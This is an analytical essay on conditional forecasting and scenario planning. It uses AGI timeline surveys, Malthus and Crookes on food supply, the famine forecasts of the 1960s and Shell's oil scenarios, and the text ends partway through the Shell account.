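# Conditional forecasting and scenario planning for AI when the premises change

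## Forecasts, premises and scenarios: the basic ideas

Conditional forecasting and scenario planning are two ways to prepare for a future that may not resemble the past. A conditional forecaster says what to expect if a named condition holds and, ideally, if it does not. A scenario planner describes several different futures and checks a plan against each. Both methods address a familiar problem in long-range forecasting. A forecast can fail despite sound calculation because one of its premises changes. A premise is anything a forecaster or planner assumes, whether or not they write it down.

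In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, treated this as the latest large survey of experts. Prediction markets and models built on computing trends had earlier central estimates, in the 2030s. Some leaders of the top laboratories expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, within one to four years.

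The 2047 figure depends on assumptions about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Investors have to keep paying for larger data centres, and chip factories, many of the most advanced of them in Taiwan, have to keep delivering. The date also depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute, and on whether models keep improving as regularly with scale as they have so far. Politics matters too, because a government could ban or ration large training runs, and a war could cut off the supply of chips. The questionnaire stated only one premise, that scientific work continues without major disruption. Respondents made their own assumptions about the rest, and surely not all the same ones.

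The definition of the event being forecast also acts like a premise. The same survey asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation rather than every task. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, even though the question asked only about feasibility, not whether businesses would adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

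### What a miss counts against

The encyclopedia article *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic* defines a forecast broadly, as a statement, checkable in principle, about an unknown and uncertain event. The kind of statement a forecaster makes matters a good deal because each kind is open to a different criticism.

An unconditional forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, after accounting for how likely each premise is to hold. If a blockade of Taiwan delays AGI by a decade, the forecaster can't use the blockade as an excuse, because they should have allowed for blockades in proportion to their likelihood. A single miss is weak evidence against a probabilistic forecast. The fair test is calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which Sarma and colleagues report that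 AGI forecasting lacks.

A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, if a named premise holds. If the premise fails, the forecast no longer applies. In *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, the political scientist William Ascher (2005) gives the example of a global warming forecast that assumes governments will not enact the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. If they do enact it, he argues, the gap between the forecast and the actual climate is not a forecast error in the ordinary sense. The forecaster is still responsible for the link between premise and outcome, but critics can test that link only if the premise came true or someone reruns the model with the inputs that actually occurred. Ascher concedes that policy premises rarely hold precisely, so clean tests are scarce.

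A forecaster can abuse this protection by choosing a condition that nobody expected to hold, and the encyclopedia article dismisses predictions that rest on "entirely improbable assumptions" as meaningless. But there is also a respectable reason to want the protection. *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-term energy forecasts by Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), points out that a warning may lead people to avoid the problem, in which case the numerical miss is a sign that the forecast worked. A forecast of what happens "if nobody acts" is not proved wrong when people act, as a flat prediction of disaster would be.

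A projection is the output of a model run on assumed inputs, which makes it a numerical conditional forecast. The modeller is responsible for the model, but responsibility for the inputs lies with whoever chose them. Analysts at the U.S. Census Bureau write that the accuracy of population projections will depend on the validity of the assumptions and on how well the demographers quantify them. Readers tend to overlook that projections are conditional. In the *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, staff of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) note that their models exist mainly for policy analysis, but that many users read the projections as forecasts, so the agency has to explain its misses.

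A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually one of a set and often given no probability. A scenario can be good even if it never happens, but readers can fairly criticize it if its parts do not fit together, if the whole set left out the kind of future that arrived, or if nobody planned differently after reading it. Because events can hardly refute a scenario, the method's worth is hard to establish.

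### The arithmetic of a single premise

A short formula connects the conditional and the unconditional forecast. Let A be the event that a system meeting some agreed definition of AGI exists by the end of 2035, and let C be the premise that the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing at its recent rate until then. Write P(A|C) for the probability of A if C holds. Since C either holds or does not, there are two routes to A, and the law of total probability adds them up:

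P(A) = P(A|C) × P(C) + P(A|not C) × P(not C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts P(A|C) at 0.6, P(A|not C) at 0.15 and P(C) at 0.8. Then P(A) is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.51. If chip supplies falter and the forecaster cuts P(C) to 0.3, the two terms become 0.18 and 0.105, and P(A) falls to 0.285. The forecaster changes only P(C) and keeps the two conditional probabilities. In this example, P(A) = 0.15 + 0.45 × P(C), so each 10-point drop in P(C) lowers P(A) by 4.5 points. The 0.45 is the difference in the probability of A between worlds where C holds and worlds where it doesn't, and it doesn't measure the effect of deliberately restricting compute.

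A reader who received only the 0.51 cannot do any of this, even after hearing that the premise has become much less likely. Very different beliefs lead to the same headline number:

| Chance of A if C holds | Chance of A if C fails | Chance of A when P(C) = 0.8 | Chance of A when P(C) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.285 |
| 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.485 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.785 |

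In the middle row, compute hardly matters, so the bad news about chips leaves P(A) almost unchanged. The bottom row would be strange for growth in compute but natural if C were a ban on large training runs. If someone knows only that P(A) was 0.51 when P(C) was 0.8, the correct P(A) after the change could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.82.

### Three ways for a premise to fail

The formula still works when a named premise turns out false. If growth in compute stops, the reader sets P(C) to zero and the forecast becomes 0.15. But the forecaster must have published both branches, and until the premise is settled, someone must also have an estimate of P(C). Often one or the other is missing. The National Academies, assessing official US population projections, found that the demographers do a good job of reporting where errors could come from (the baseline population, fertility, mortality,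 migration) but do not state how uncertain each of these inputs is. In the formula's terms, they supply P(A|C) but not P(C).

A change in an unnamed premise is harder to handle, because there is no C to give a new probability. Makridakis (1981) argued in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* that all statistical forecasting assumes some stability in the data, and that forecasters tend to forget or fail to say this. Other omissions are more specific. Ascher observes that long-term environmental models often had no input for technological progress, and that the early models of the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, allowed for no policy response to rising pollution or dwindling resources. Critics of Thomas Malthus make much the same complaint about his account of population and food.

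The usual advice is to write down more of the premises. Jonathan Koomey, in Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting*, says that every forecast has hidden assumptions and that the best forecasters make them explicit. Ascher suggests starting with a deliberately broad map of possible influences and then selecting the few that go into the model. Both suggestions seem right, but both are limited because a list of premises contains only what somebody thought of.

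The remaining kind of failure is harder to spot. Forecasters state a premise, and it may even come true, but the link between the premise and the outcome changes. American energy forecasts of the 1970s are an example. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of them, compiled by the Department of Energy, with actual energy use in 2000, which was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost every forecaster had considered so low a figure implausible. Forecasters working after the oil shocks knew that oil could become expensive, but they underestimated how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response. A conditional forecast such as "if oil is expensive, energy use will be X" would also have failed, because the relation between prices, growth and energy use was changing.

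A regime change is a shift in the process that produces the data, after which past patterns no longer hold. The econometrician David Hendry, who has studied how regime changes affect forecasts, lists four conditions for a model-based forecast to succeed in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2008): there must be regularities, they must be informative about the future, the method must capture them, and it must exclude the irregularities that would swamp them. The forecaster controls only the last two.

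A toy case shows how a forecast can fail when a premise changes. Suppose a quantity has a normal level of 10 and, after any disturbance, moves halfway back to it each year. An analyst who fits a model to its history will estimate that level correctly. Then the normal level jumps to 20, and the quantity settles there. The model still assumes a return to 10, so it forecasts 15 every year until someone re-estimates it. The crude rule "next year will be like this year" correctly gives 20. Hendry shows more generally that methods with no causal content can forecast better than causal ones when the economy no longer matches the model. Hendry also warns against choosing models for policy by their forecasting record. The toy case suggests why, since the crude rule forecasts correctly but can't help a minister estimate the effect of a new tax.

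The worked example has the same problem. The step from 0.51 to 0.285 depends on P(A|C) staying at 0.6 and P(A|not C) staying at 0.15 while P(C) falls. Suppose the chip shortage drives researchers to find methods that need far less compute, so that P(A|not C) rises from 0.15 to 0.4. Then P(A) is 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46, only slightly below the original 0.51, and a reader who applied the formula with the old figures would have lowered the forecast too far.

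### Ascher on core assumptions and assumption drag

*Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978) compared fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, economics, energy, transportation and technology with what happened. It found mainly that a forecaster's core assumptions matter more to accuracy than the choice of technique. Core assumptions are premises about the setting in which a trend will unfold, for instance that energy will stay cheap or that families will stay large. A technique mostly works out the consequences of these assumptions, so a simple method is enough when they are right, and even a sophisticated one will not make up for wrong ones.

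This evidence is weakened by the fact that nobody assigned the techniques at random, and forecasters who chose different techniques also differed in skill, in date and in whom they worked for. Later work in other settings supports the same conclusion, though. Glas and Heinisch (2021) used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who report their assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates, interest rates and wages along with their forecasts. The respondents could have improved their macroeconomic forecasts considerably by getting those assumptions right.

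Ascher also described assumption drag, which is forecasters' continued use of core assumptions after evidence has shown them to be out of date. It can follow any of the three failures, since it concerns the delay between a premise becoming invalid and the forecaster abandoning it. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) uses assumption drag to explain why Danish road forecasts became less accurate. The oil crises of 1973 and 1979 raised petrol prices, real wages fell, and traffic in Denmark declined for the first time in decades. Forecasters recalibrated their models on the assumption that the decline would last, but traffic boomed in the 1980s. The error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3 percent in the second half of the 1970s to 55 percent in the second half of the 1980s.

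The Danish forecasters did update on the events of the 1970s, but they mistook a temporary shock for a permanent change and then kept that assumption. Assumption drag is the best explanation Flyvbjerg and colleagues have for this. They could not test it directly, but it fits the wider pattern in their data, which cover 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Forecast accuracy did not improve over thirty years, regardless of any changes in modelling technique, and they conclude that more realistic assumptions would probably help more than better models.

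Flyvbjerg and colleagues' rail figures suggest that not every bad premise is an honest mistake. When two German outliers are excluded, forecasters overestimated passenger numbers on more than nine in ten rail projects, by 106 percent on average. Errors in road forecasts went in both directions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues find the rail errors too lopsided to be explained by ordinary uncertainty, and suspect that promoters had learned that inflated forecasts get railways built. Asking such forecasters to state their premises more clearly will not make the premises true, but it will let outsiders challenge them.

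Forecasters and planners have drawn four lessons from this record, and each can be tested against cases in food supply, oil, climate, flood defence and AI policy. The first is to give a single best estimate and update it often to keep its premises current. Sarma and colleagues, for example, want monitoring of AI to resemble quantitative finance more than traditional technology forecasting. The second is to use scenarios without probabilities, as defence planners do when they prepare for a contingency without first agreeing how likely it is. The third is to make explicit conditional forecasts, whose advocates object that decision-makers can't learn from a bare number or a story what would change the outcome. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance, for instance, reveals little about whether a given policy would make it more or less likely. The fourth is to rely less on forecasts and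 choose a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many futures but may not be the best in any. Planners can look for one that keeps regret small, where regret is the shortfall from the best plan for whichever future arrives. A robust plan usually comes with indicators, which are observable facts that show which future is arriving, and triggers, which are the levels at which planners should act or reconsider. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Ascher doubts that anyone can escape forecasting this way, because a planner who changes course still has to project where each alternative leads.

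## Food supply from Malthus to the Green Revolution

Forecasters have tried to predict the world's food supply for more than two centuries, long enough for readers to check their premises as well as their conclusions. The best-known forecasts are pessimistic and have a poor reputation, but some of the forecasters were more careful than their critics allow. Two of them, Thomas Malthus in 1798 and William Crookes in 1898, made conditional predictions.

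### Malthus's two series

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus compared how fast population and food production could grow. He noted that the population of the United States, where food was plentiful and couples married early, had doubled in 25 years, and he concluded that any unchecked population keeps doubling at that pace. He allowed that Britain might double its food output in the first 25 years by ploughing more land and encouraging agriculture, but he thought it impossible to double output again in the next 25. He assumed instead that output could rise by at most the same absolute amount every 25 years, and he considered even that "certainly far beyond the truth".

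Malthus started with a Britain of 7 million people and just enough food for them. After 50 years the population would be 28 million, with food for 21 million. After a century it would be 112 million, with food for 35 million. For the whole world, he projected that population would grow as 1, 2, 4, 8 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4 over successive 25-year periods. After n periods, population would be 2ⁿ and food n + 1, so after nine periods, or 225 years, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10.

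Scientific American's *Are Malthus's Predicted 1798 Food Shortages Coming True?* (2008) puts the world's population at about 800 million in 1798 and 6.7 billion in 2008, an increase by a factor of 8.4. Over those 210 years, Malthus's population series grows by a factor of about 338 and his food series by a factor of 9.4, so actual population grew more slowly than even his food series. Food output must have roughly kept up with population, and it outgrew his food series if the average person ate an eighth more in 2008 than in 1798. The food series was never far wrong, but the population series was too high by a factor of 40.

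Malthus is usually criticized for overlooking technology, and he did write at a bad time to judge it. Bennett (1937), in *Trends of Yield in Major Wheat Regions since 1885*, estimated that British wheat yields rose from 8 bushels an acre in 1200 to 15 in 1750, and then to about 27 by 1850. Malthus wrote during the period of faster growth, but most of the history available to him came from before it. Still, the 80 percent rise in yields in the century to 1850 was well short of the fivefold increase in food that he allowed Britain.

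Trade and foreign land made up much of the difference. By 1898 the United Kingdom, which included Ireland as Malthus's calculation for Britain had not, had 40 million people and imported three quarters of its wheat. Wheat that cost 100 shillings to grow at home cost 67 shillings to grow in the United States. Malthus left imports out of his calculation for Britain. They were irrelevant to his calculation for the world, which failed mainly because of its premise about births.

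Malthus had written down that premise, or something close to it. The *Essay on Population* begins with two postulates, that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay nearly as it is. The second has probably held up, but contraception, family planning and city life changed the connection between passion and the number of children. By 2008 the world average was 2.6 children per woman, and some societies had fallen below the 2.1 needed to replace their population.

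It is fairer to read Malthus's two series as a conditional forecast whose condition he thought would never hold. He never expected 512 people to share food for 10, since a population can't outgrow the food that keeps it alive, and he wrote that no known society had ever let population grow with perfect freedom. He used the series to show that something must always be holding population back. He was arguing against the hope, which he associated with the philosopher William Godwin, that society could become equal and free of want.

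Malthus described how this check would work, without giving a date for a famine. Suppose a country's food comfortably supports 7 million people. The population grows before the food supply does, so the same food has to feed 7.5 or 8 million. More labourers compete for work, wages fall, food prices rise, and couples put off marriage because they can't support a family. Population growth stops. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to clear and manure more land until food per person recovers, and then the cycle starts again.

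Even on the fairer reading, part of Malthus's argument fails. One of his three main propositions was that population "does invariably increase where there are the means of subsistence". This has no date either, but history can test it, and birth rates fell furthest in the societies with the most to eat. A weaker version of the argument could still be true. According to Scientific American, economic growth has partly consisted of depleting oil, groundwater, forests and fisheries, so Malthus may turn out to have been early rather than wrong. But unless someone gives this claim a date or a threshold, no harvest can count as evidence against it.

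### Crookes and the wheat of 1931

William Crookes, a British scientist, did give a date. In his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), he counted the world's "bread-eaters", by which he meant mainly Europeans and people of European descent. Their number had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million. At 4.5 bushels a head for food and seed, they needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year. The latest harvest had supplied 1,921 million, and stocks from earlier years had hidden most of the gap.

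Crookes then looked for more land in the wheat-growing countries and found little. The United States, he said, had practically no suitable prairie left. Canada's wheat area had grown by less than 500,000 acres since 1884, and he thought it could never reach the 500 million acres some people claimed. Siberia was too cold, and enthusiasts had greatly overrated Argentina. Together the countries could add at most about 100 million acres to the existing 163 million. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that would feed the growing number of bread-eaters until 1931. Ten years later the world would need another 330 million bushels, and Crookes could see nowhere to grow them.

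Crookes's other, more hopeful forecast assumed that farmers would give their wheat more nitrogen. Wheat needs "fixed" nitrogen, which is nitrogen in a compound that plants can take up. At Rothamsted, an experimental farm in England, John Lawes and Henry Gilbert had grown wheat on one field for 13 years without manure and averaged 11.9 bushels an acre. Over the next 13 years they added nitrate of soda and other minerals and averaged 36.4. Crookes calculated that raising the world average to 20 bushels an acre would produce 3,260 million bushels from the existing land. This would take 12 million tons of nitrate a year, about ten times what Chile, the main source, was exporting. At that rate, the Chilean deposits would last no more than four years.

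Chemists therefore had to fix nitrogen from the air. Crookes had shown that a strong electric current could make air burn and form nitrogen compounds. He estimated that with power from Niagara Falls, nitrate made this way would cost £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate. He expected the chemists to succeed, so he was not simply predicting famine. He named a premise, explained why it mattered, put numbers and a date on it, and described what would happen whether or not it held.

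The premise came true, though by a different process. In the years before the First World War, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed an industrial method of making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. By 1931 the world had too much wheat, and prices had collapsed. Chemists appear to have averted the shortage, as Crookes had said they would.

The harvest figures do not support that story. Harvests vary a lot with the weather, so five-year averages are safer to compare. In the National Bureau of Economic Research's series *Wheat Crop for WORLD*, the average rose 74 percent, from 2,667 million bushels in 1893–97 to 4,651 million in 1929–33. (The series starts from a higher level than Crookes's figures, so only the growth is comparable.) *The shadow of the world's future*, a book on how many people the earth could support, puts the world's average yield at slightly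 over 14 bushels in 1921, only about 10 percent above Crookes's 12.7. For the crop to grow by 74 percent, the land under wheat must have grown by nearly 60 percent.

On these figures, more than four fifths of the growth came from extra land. Russell, in *Machine Age Spoils a Prophecy*, a newspaper article from about 1931, put the gain from higher yields at almost half a billion bushels, which would leave about three quarters of the increase to land. Both estimates are rough, and neither can separate the effect of fertiliser from that of better seed and better ploughing, or show how far yields on the old fields would have dropped without fertiliser. But the extra land alone would have raised the crop by more than 45 percent, the growth Crookes expected in the number of bread-eaters.

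Much of this land was in places that Crookes had written off. He had thought the American prairie was used up, but in the second part of the study, Bennett (1938) traced the wheat area of North Dakota and Montana from about 4 million acres around 1900 to 14.6 million in the early 1930s. Montana grew little wheat before Congress made the homestead law more generous in 1909. Australia's wheat area grew from 3 million acres in 1885 to 18 million in 1930. Russell named Canada first among the countries that had greatly extended their acreage. Nitrogen fertiliser did not make these new regions productive. Farmers on the northern American plains used very little fertiliser of any kind outside the wetter east, and Australian farmers mostly used phosphates. Fertiliser did matter in places such as northern Europe and Italy, where yields rose steadily but the wheat area hardly grew.

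Crookes's worldwide total was much more accurate than his country-by-country survey. If the 163 million acres he started from grew by nearly 60 percent, the world had added close to 100 million acres by the early 1930s, the most he had thought possible. He was wrong to think the land would then run out. Russell explained that harvesting an acre had taken 30 to 40 hours by hand but took 45 minutes with a combine harvester, so farmers could make money on dry land that had been good only for grazing. By 1938 the annual crop was over 1,400 million bushels larger than in 1931, more than four times the extra wheat for 1941 that Crookes had been unable to find a source for.

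Crookes was also wrong about demand for wheat. He treated it as irreplaceable for the "great Caucasian race", and consumption per person had been rising for decades. By 1931 consumption per person was falling because people were eating more fruit and vegetables.

Some contemporaries noticed the weak points. The Spectator of 10 September 1898 expected things to turn out "not so black as they are painted", as with an earlier scare about coal. *Nature*'s *Science and Food Supply* (1930) recalled that Lawes and Gilbert, whose experiment supplied Crookes's best evidence, had not shared his anxiety. A New Zealand newspaper article of 1909, *Prophecy or Guesswork?*, argued that low prices had held back wheat production and that output in Australasia would double if prices stayed high. Crookes himself said in the address that higher wheat prices would make farmers cultivate their land better, but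 he left this effect out of his calculations.

A severe wheat shortage did come within the period Crookes forecast, in 1917–18, but limits of land or nitrogen played no part in it. *Wheat and War, 1914-18 and Now* (Bennett, 1939) found that wheat use outside Russia fell more than 20 percent below its likely peacetime level. Harvests in unblockaded Europe were small, Russia could not export, and there were too few ships to carry Australian and Argentine grain. Crookes had warned that an enemy would treat wheat as contraband and that Britain at best held 14 weeks' supply. In 1917 he reissued his argument as a book, *The Wheat Problem*, with a reply to his critics, just as Parliament was adopting a policy of growing more food at home. The economist Joseph Davis reexamined the whole forecast in 1932. His obituary, *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), quotes his conclusion that the main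 obstacles to rising living standards were "political and social factors, not natural or economic limitations".

Crookes's forecast suggests that stating a premise is not enough. He predicted that nobody would starve if chemists learned to fix nitrogen, and that the world would run short of food by the 1930s if they failed. The first prediction came true and looks like a success. The second was probably wrong, because it depended on further premises about land, machinery, diet and prices. A forecaster who makes AI progress conditional on compute alone takes the same risk.

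### The famine forecasts of the 1960s

The next famous warnings were blunter. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, predicted that famine would spread through the poor countries by the mid-1970s and that American grain could not feed them all. They proposed a form of battlefield triage in which the United States would stop sending food to countries it could not save, including India. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes.

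Both books assumed that harvests in poor countries could not rise quickly enough. That premise was going out of date as the authors wrote. Plant breeders had developed short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy grain without falling over, so farmers could give the plants far more fertiliser and water. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already sowing the new wheats when the books appeared. The rise in yields that followed became known as the Green Revolution. This time Crookes's remedy did much of what he had hoped, because the new varieties needed factory-made nitrogen to reach their full yield.

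In *Prospects for global food security*, the agricultural economists McCalla and Revoredo-Giha (2001) compared half a century of food forecasts with what happened. They found no significant famine since the Second World War that came from a persistent shortfall in supply. Government policy did much to cause China's famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people, and war and politics have brought famine to other countries since. Large shipments of food aid held off famine in India in the late 1960s, and the gains of the Green Revolution followed in the 1970s. The world was able to grow enough food, contrary to the predictions of the Paddocks and Ehrlich.

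Ehrlich has continued to argue that the danger is real. Ehrlich and Harte (2015) write that more than 800 million people are malnourished and perhaps another 2 billion lack enough of some essential nutrient. This is a serious claim about the present, but it does not support Ehrlich's earlier forecast of mass death within a particular decade, since chronic hunger on that scale can exist while the food supply grows. He now describes an ongoing condition instead of predicting an event by a certain date, which is roughly the position Malthus started from.

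### Fifty years of food projections

Meanwhile, official agencies were using models to make projections. McCalla and Revoredo-Giha counted at least 30 quantitative estimates of future world food supplies made over fifty years. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had published them regularly since the 1960s, and other bodies occasionally. Some models extended past trends, while others simulated world trade. The models differed so much in data, dates and lists of commodities that the reviewers could not rank them and could only compare each model's figures with the outcome.

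Projections five to ten years ahead were more accurate than those 15 to 30 years ahead, because the underlying trends had less time to change. Global totals were more accurate than regional ones, and errors were larger for smaller countries and regions. Some of the global accuracy was luck, because regional errors cancelled out. In the reviewers' example, a world total within 5 percent of the truth can combine a 25 percent underestimate for one region with a 30 percent overestimate for another. Yet people mostly used the global models to assess particular countries and regions, where the models were least accurate.

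Errors for rich countries were surprisingly large, given how good their data are. McCalla and Revoredo-Giha suspect that the models could not capture complicated farm policies, which would again make politics the missing premise. The agencies' successive projections did not become more accurate, with a partial exception for FAO's short-term commodity work. FAO and USDA consistently underestimated both world production and world consumption. Random errors would fall on both sides of the truth, so this pattern suggests that the agencies kept a premise too long, much as in assumption drag, though the comparison alone can't show which premise it was.

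Even so, the models did better than the prophets. A modeller has to connect supply, demand and trade consistently, whereas an essayist can extend a few worrying trends separately. The trends affect one another, mostly through prices. Many early projections of large food gaps assumed constant prices. The gaps never appeared, because when food became scarce its price rose, farmers grew more and consumers bought less.

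An invented example shows how much the assumption of constant prices matters. Suppose that at today's price, buyers will want 110 units of grain in ten years and farmers will supply 100. A constant-price projection then shows a gap of 10 units. But if each 1 percent rise in price leads farmers to grow 0.3 units more and buyers to take 0.2 units less, a 20 percent rise brings both to 106 units and closes the gap. The modeller could reply that the projection was conditional on constant prices, but that condition was bound to fail because the shortage itself would have raised the price. The projected gap can't be a forecast of actual shortages, but it is still useful as a measure of how much prices will have to rise and who will suffer, since the people who buy less when food gets dearer are mainly the poor.

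### Judging a warning that did not come true

McCalla and Revoredo-Giha accept that a projection of what will happen if past trends continue should be judged by its accuracy. But they regard most predictions and many projections as "what if" exercises. They say it is inappropriate to test these against the actual outcome, and better to ask whether the analysis enriched the policy debate. A forecast may even have succeeded if it failed to come true because people saw the danger and avoided it. Craig and colleagues defended warnings about energy similarly.

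This is partly right. If governments respond to a warning by investing in farm research, a good harvest doesn't prove the warning wrong, and a scoring rule shouldn't lower a forecaster's score because governments acted on it.

Any forecaster can use the same defence. They can claim to have been right if the famine comes and to have prevented it if it doesn't, so neither outcome shows whether they understood anything. McCalla and Revoredo-Giha allow for this problem when they say that a projection can miss because underlying conditions changed, "possibly caused by the projections themselves", or because the model was poor. Someone still has to find out which of these explains a given miss.

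A forecaster who claims credit for preventing a disaster should be able to show that people acted because of the warning, and that they acted early enough and on a large enough scale to matter. Crookes meets this standard poorly. Even if his address spurred chemists on, most of the additional wheat in 1931 came from land that farmers ploughed for ordinary commercial reasons. Ehrlich can't claim this credit, because he had said that no programme could prevent the deaths. Breeders had also developed the new wheats before he and the Paddocks published. Older fears about population may well have helped that breeding work get funded, so warnings in general perhaps deserve some credit, even though these books do not.

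The defence does not explain the agencies' record either. A successful warning about world hunger might explain harvests larger than forecast, but not forecasts that were too high in some regions and too low in others, or large errors in rich countries that were never in danger of famine.

Readers could more easily tell a useful warning from a bad one if forecasters said beforehand what action would avert the danger, who would have to take it and by when. If nobody acts and nothing bad happens, the forecast has failed. Crookes came close to giving these details in his warning about nitrogen, but most of the famine writers did not try.

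Enriching the debate is also too low a standard for work that people rely on. Baumel points out in *How U.S. Grain Export Projections from Large Scale Agricultural Sector Models Compare* that industry groups and government agencies have used such projections as major inputs to long-term investments and policy. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, used them in its study of the upper Mississippi. Someone who enlarges a river lock because a model shows rising grain exports needs to know how often the model has been right, since calling the projection a "what if" afterwards does not recover the money.

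A false warning can help cause the disaster it predicts. The United States shipped grain to India in the late 1960s. If it had stopped, as the Paddocks advised, many Indians might have starved before the new wheats spread widely enough to feed them, and the brothers' forecast would have looked correct.

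## Shell's oil scenarios and the evidence that scenario planning works

In the late 1960s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell began to describe several possible futures at once, whereas most of the food forecasters offered only one. Shell's work before the oil shock of 1973 is still the standard success story of scenario planning. The main account is *Scenarios* (1985), the first of two articles by Pierre Wack, the French economist who directed the work. Wack is detailed and often frank about failures, but he was a retired manager describing his own department.

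### How scenarios reached Shell

Shell took scenario planning from Herman Kahn, a physicist who had worked at RAND on how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Kahn left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold similar studies to companies. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reports that after Shell's executives learned that Exxon was using the institute's work, Shell asked the planner Ted Newland to think about the distant future.

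*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes a 1967 exercise, led by Kahn, in which Newland and Wack took part. The exercise produced two futures. In the first, which Shell called the Belle Epoque, growth continued and multinational companies came to dominate world trade. In the second, the World of Internal Contradictions, producer countries restricted the supply of oil, Western governments took charge of energy, and the oil companies declined.

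Shell's ordinary planning did not allow for the second future. Since 1965 the company had used a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered the whole chain from oil well to petrol station for six years ahead. Wack writes that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Shell's experimental longer-term studies suggested that this world would end. Demand would use up the spare capacity and the Middle East would have to supply the rest, but the Gulf producers would have good reasons to limit production. Doing so might let them corner the market for 10 to 15 years.

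Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French subsidiary, did not help managers reach a decision. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four futures. Each future suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted with one another.

In 1971, Wack's team in London wrote four scenarios: growth as usual, a tripling of producer governments' tax take, weak economic growth, and coal and nuclear power displacing some of the oil. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not use them. Wack thought the managers could handle uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. But for drilling they had geological theories and comparable sites to guide them, and the scenarios offered no similar guidance.

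### Rain that has already fallen

Wack came to think that the decisive step was separating what is uncertain from what is "predetermined". A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, we can know without predicting the weather that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later.

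Wack's team looked for the equivalent in the oil market. American oil production had peaked, gas production was levelling off and too few nuclear plants were running, so imported oil had to meet much of the growth in American demand for energy. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12 percent a year and its demand for oil by about 20 percent.

The planners then asked how much oil each producer country had and how much income it could usefully spend. They found no country with both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them quickly. Indonesia had a large population that needed the money, but it lacked the reserves. Saudi Arabia had the reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend. The oil companies' plans required it to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, although the Saudis would do better to leave oil in the ground than to bank the proceeds while currencies lost value.

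Wack concluded that a supply disruption and a steep price rise were predetermined, but that the date, the size of the rise and governments' reactions were uncertain.

In September 1972 the team presented a new set of scenarios to Shell's top managers. In one family, the disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation. Its scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the other family, enough energy somehow became available. The team included this second family to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before.

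The planners nicknamed the business-as-usual scenario "three miracles". Explorers would have to find enough oil in every promising region, producer countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would remain. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves required. If there were only three such regions and their chances were independent, the probability of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent. Managers had regarded business as usual as the cautious forecast, but Wack showed them that it depended on several unlikely premises.

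The scenarios impressed top managers and seemed to impress the next level down. Yet within months Wack found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that the planners had focused on writing a good document when they needed to change how managers saw the world, because managers act on their own view of it.

In their 1973 scenarios, Shell's planners treated the disruption as the expected future and dropped the reassuring family of scenarios. They kept two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early. A new plant took roughly 5 years to bring into service and roughly 15 to pay off. The planners warned exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their industry was about to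 become a low-growth one.

### What Shell gained, and what historians dispute

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab producers cut output and embargoed some of Israel's allies, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Shell's scenarios had described this kind of shock but placed it two years later than it happened.

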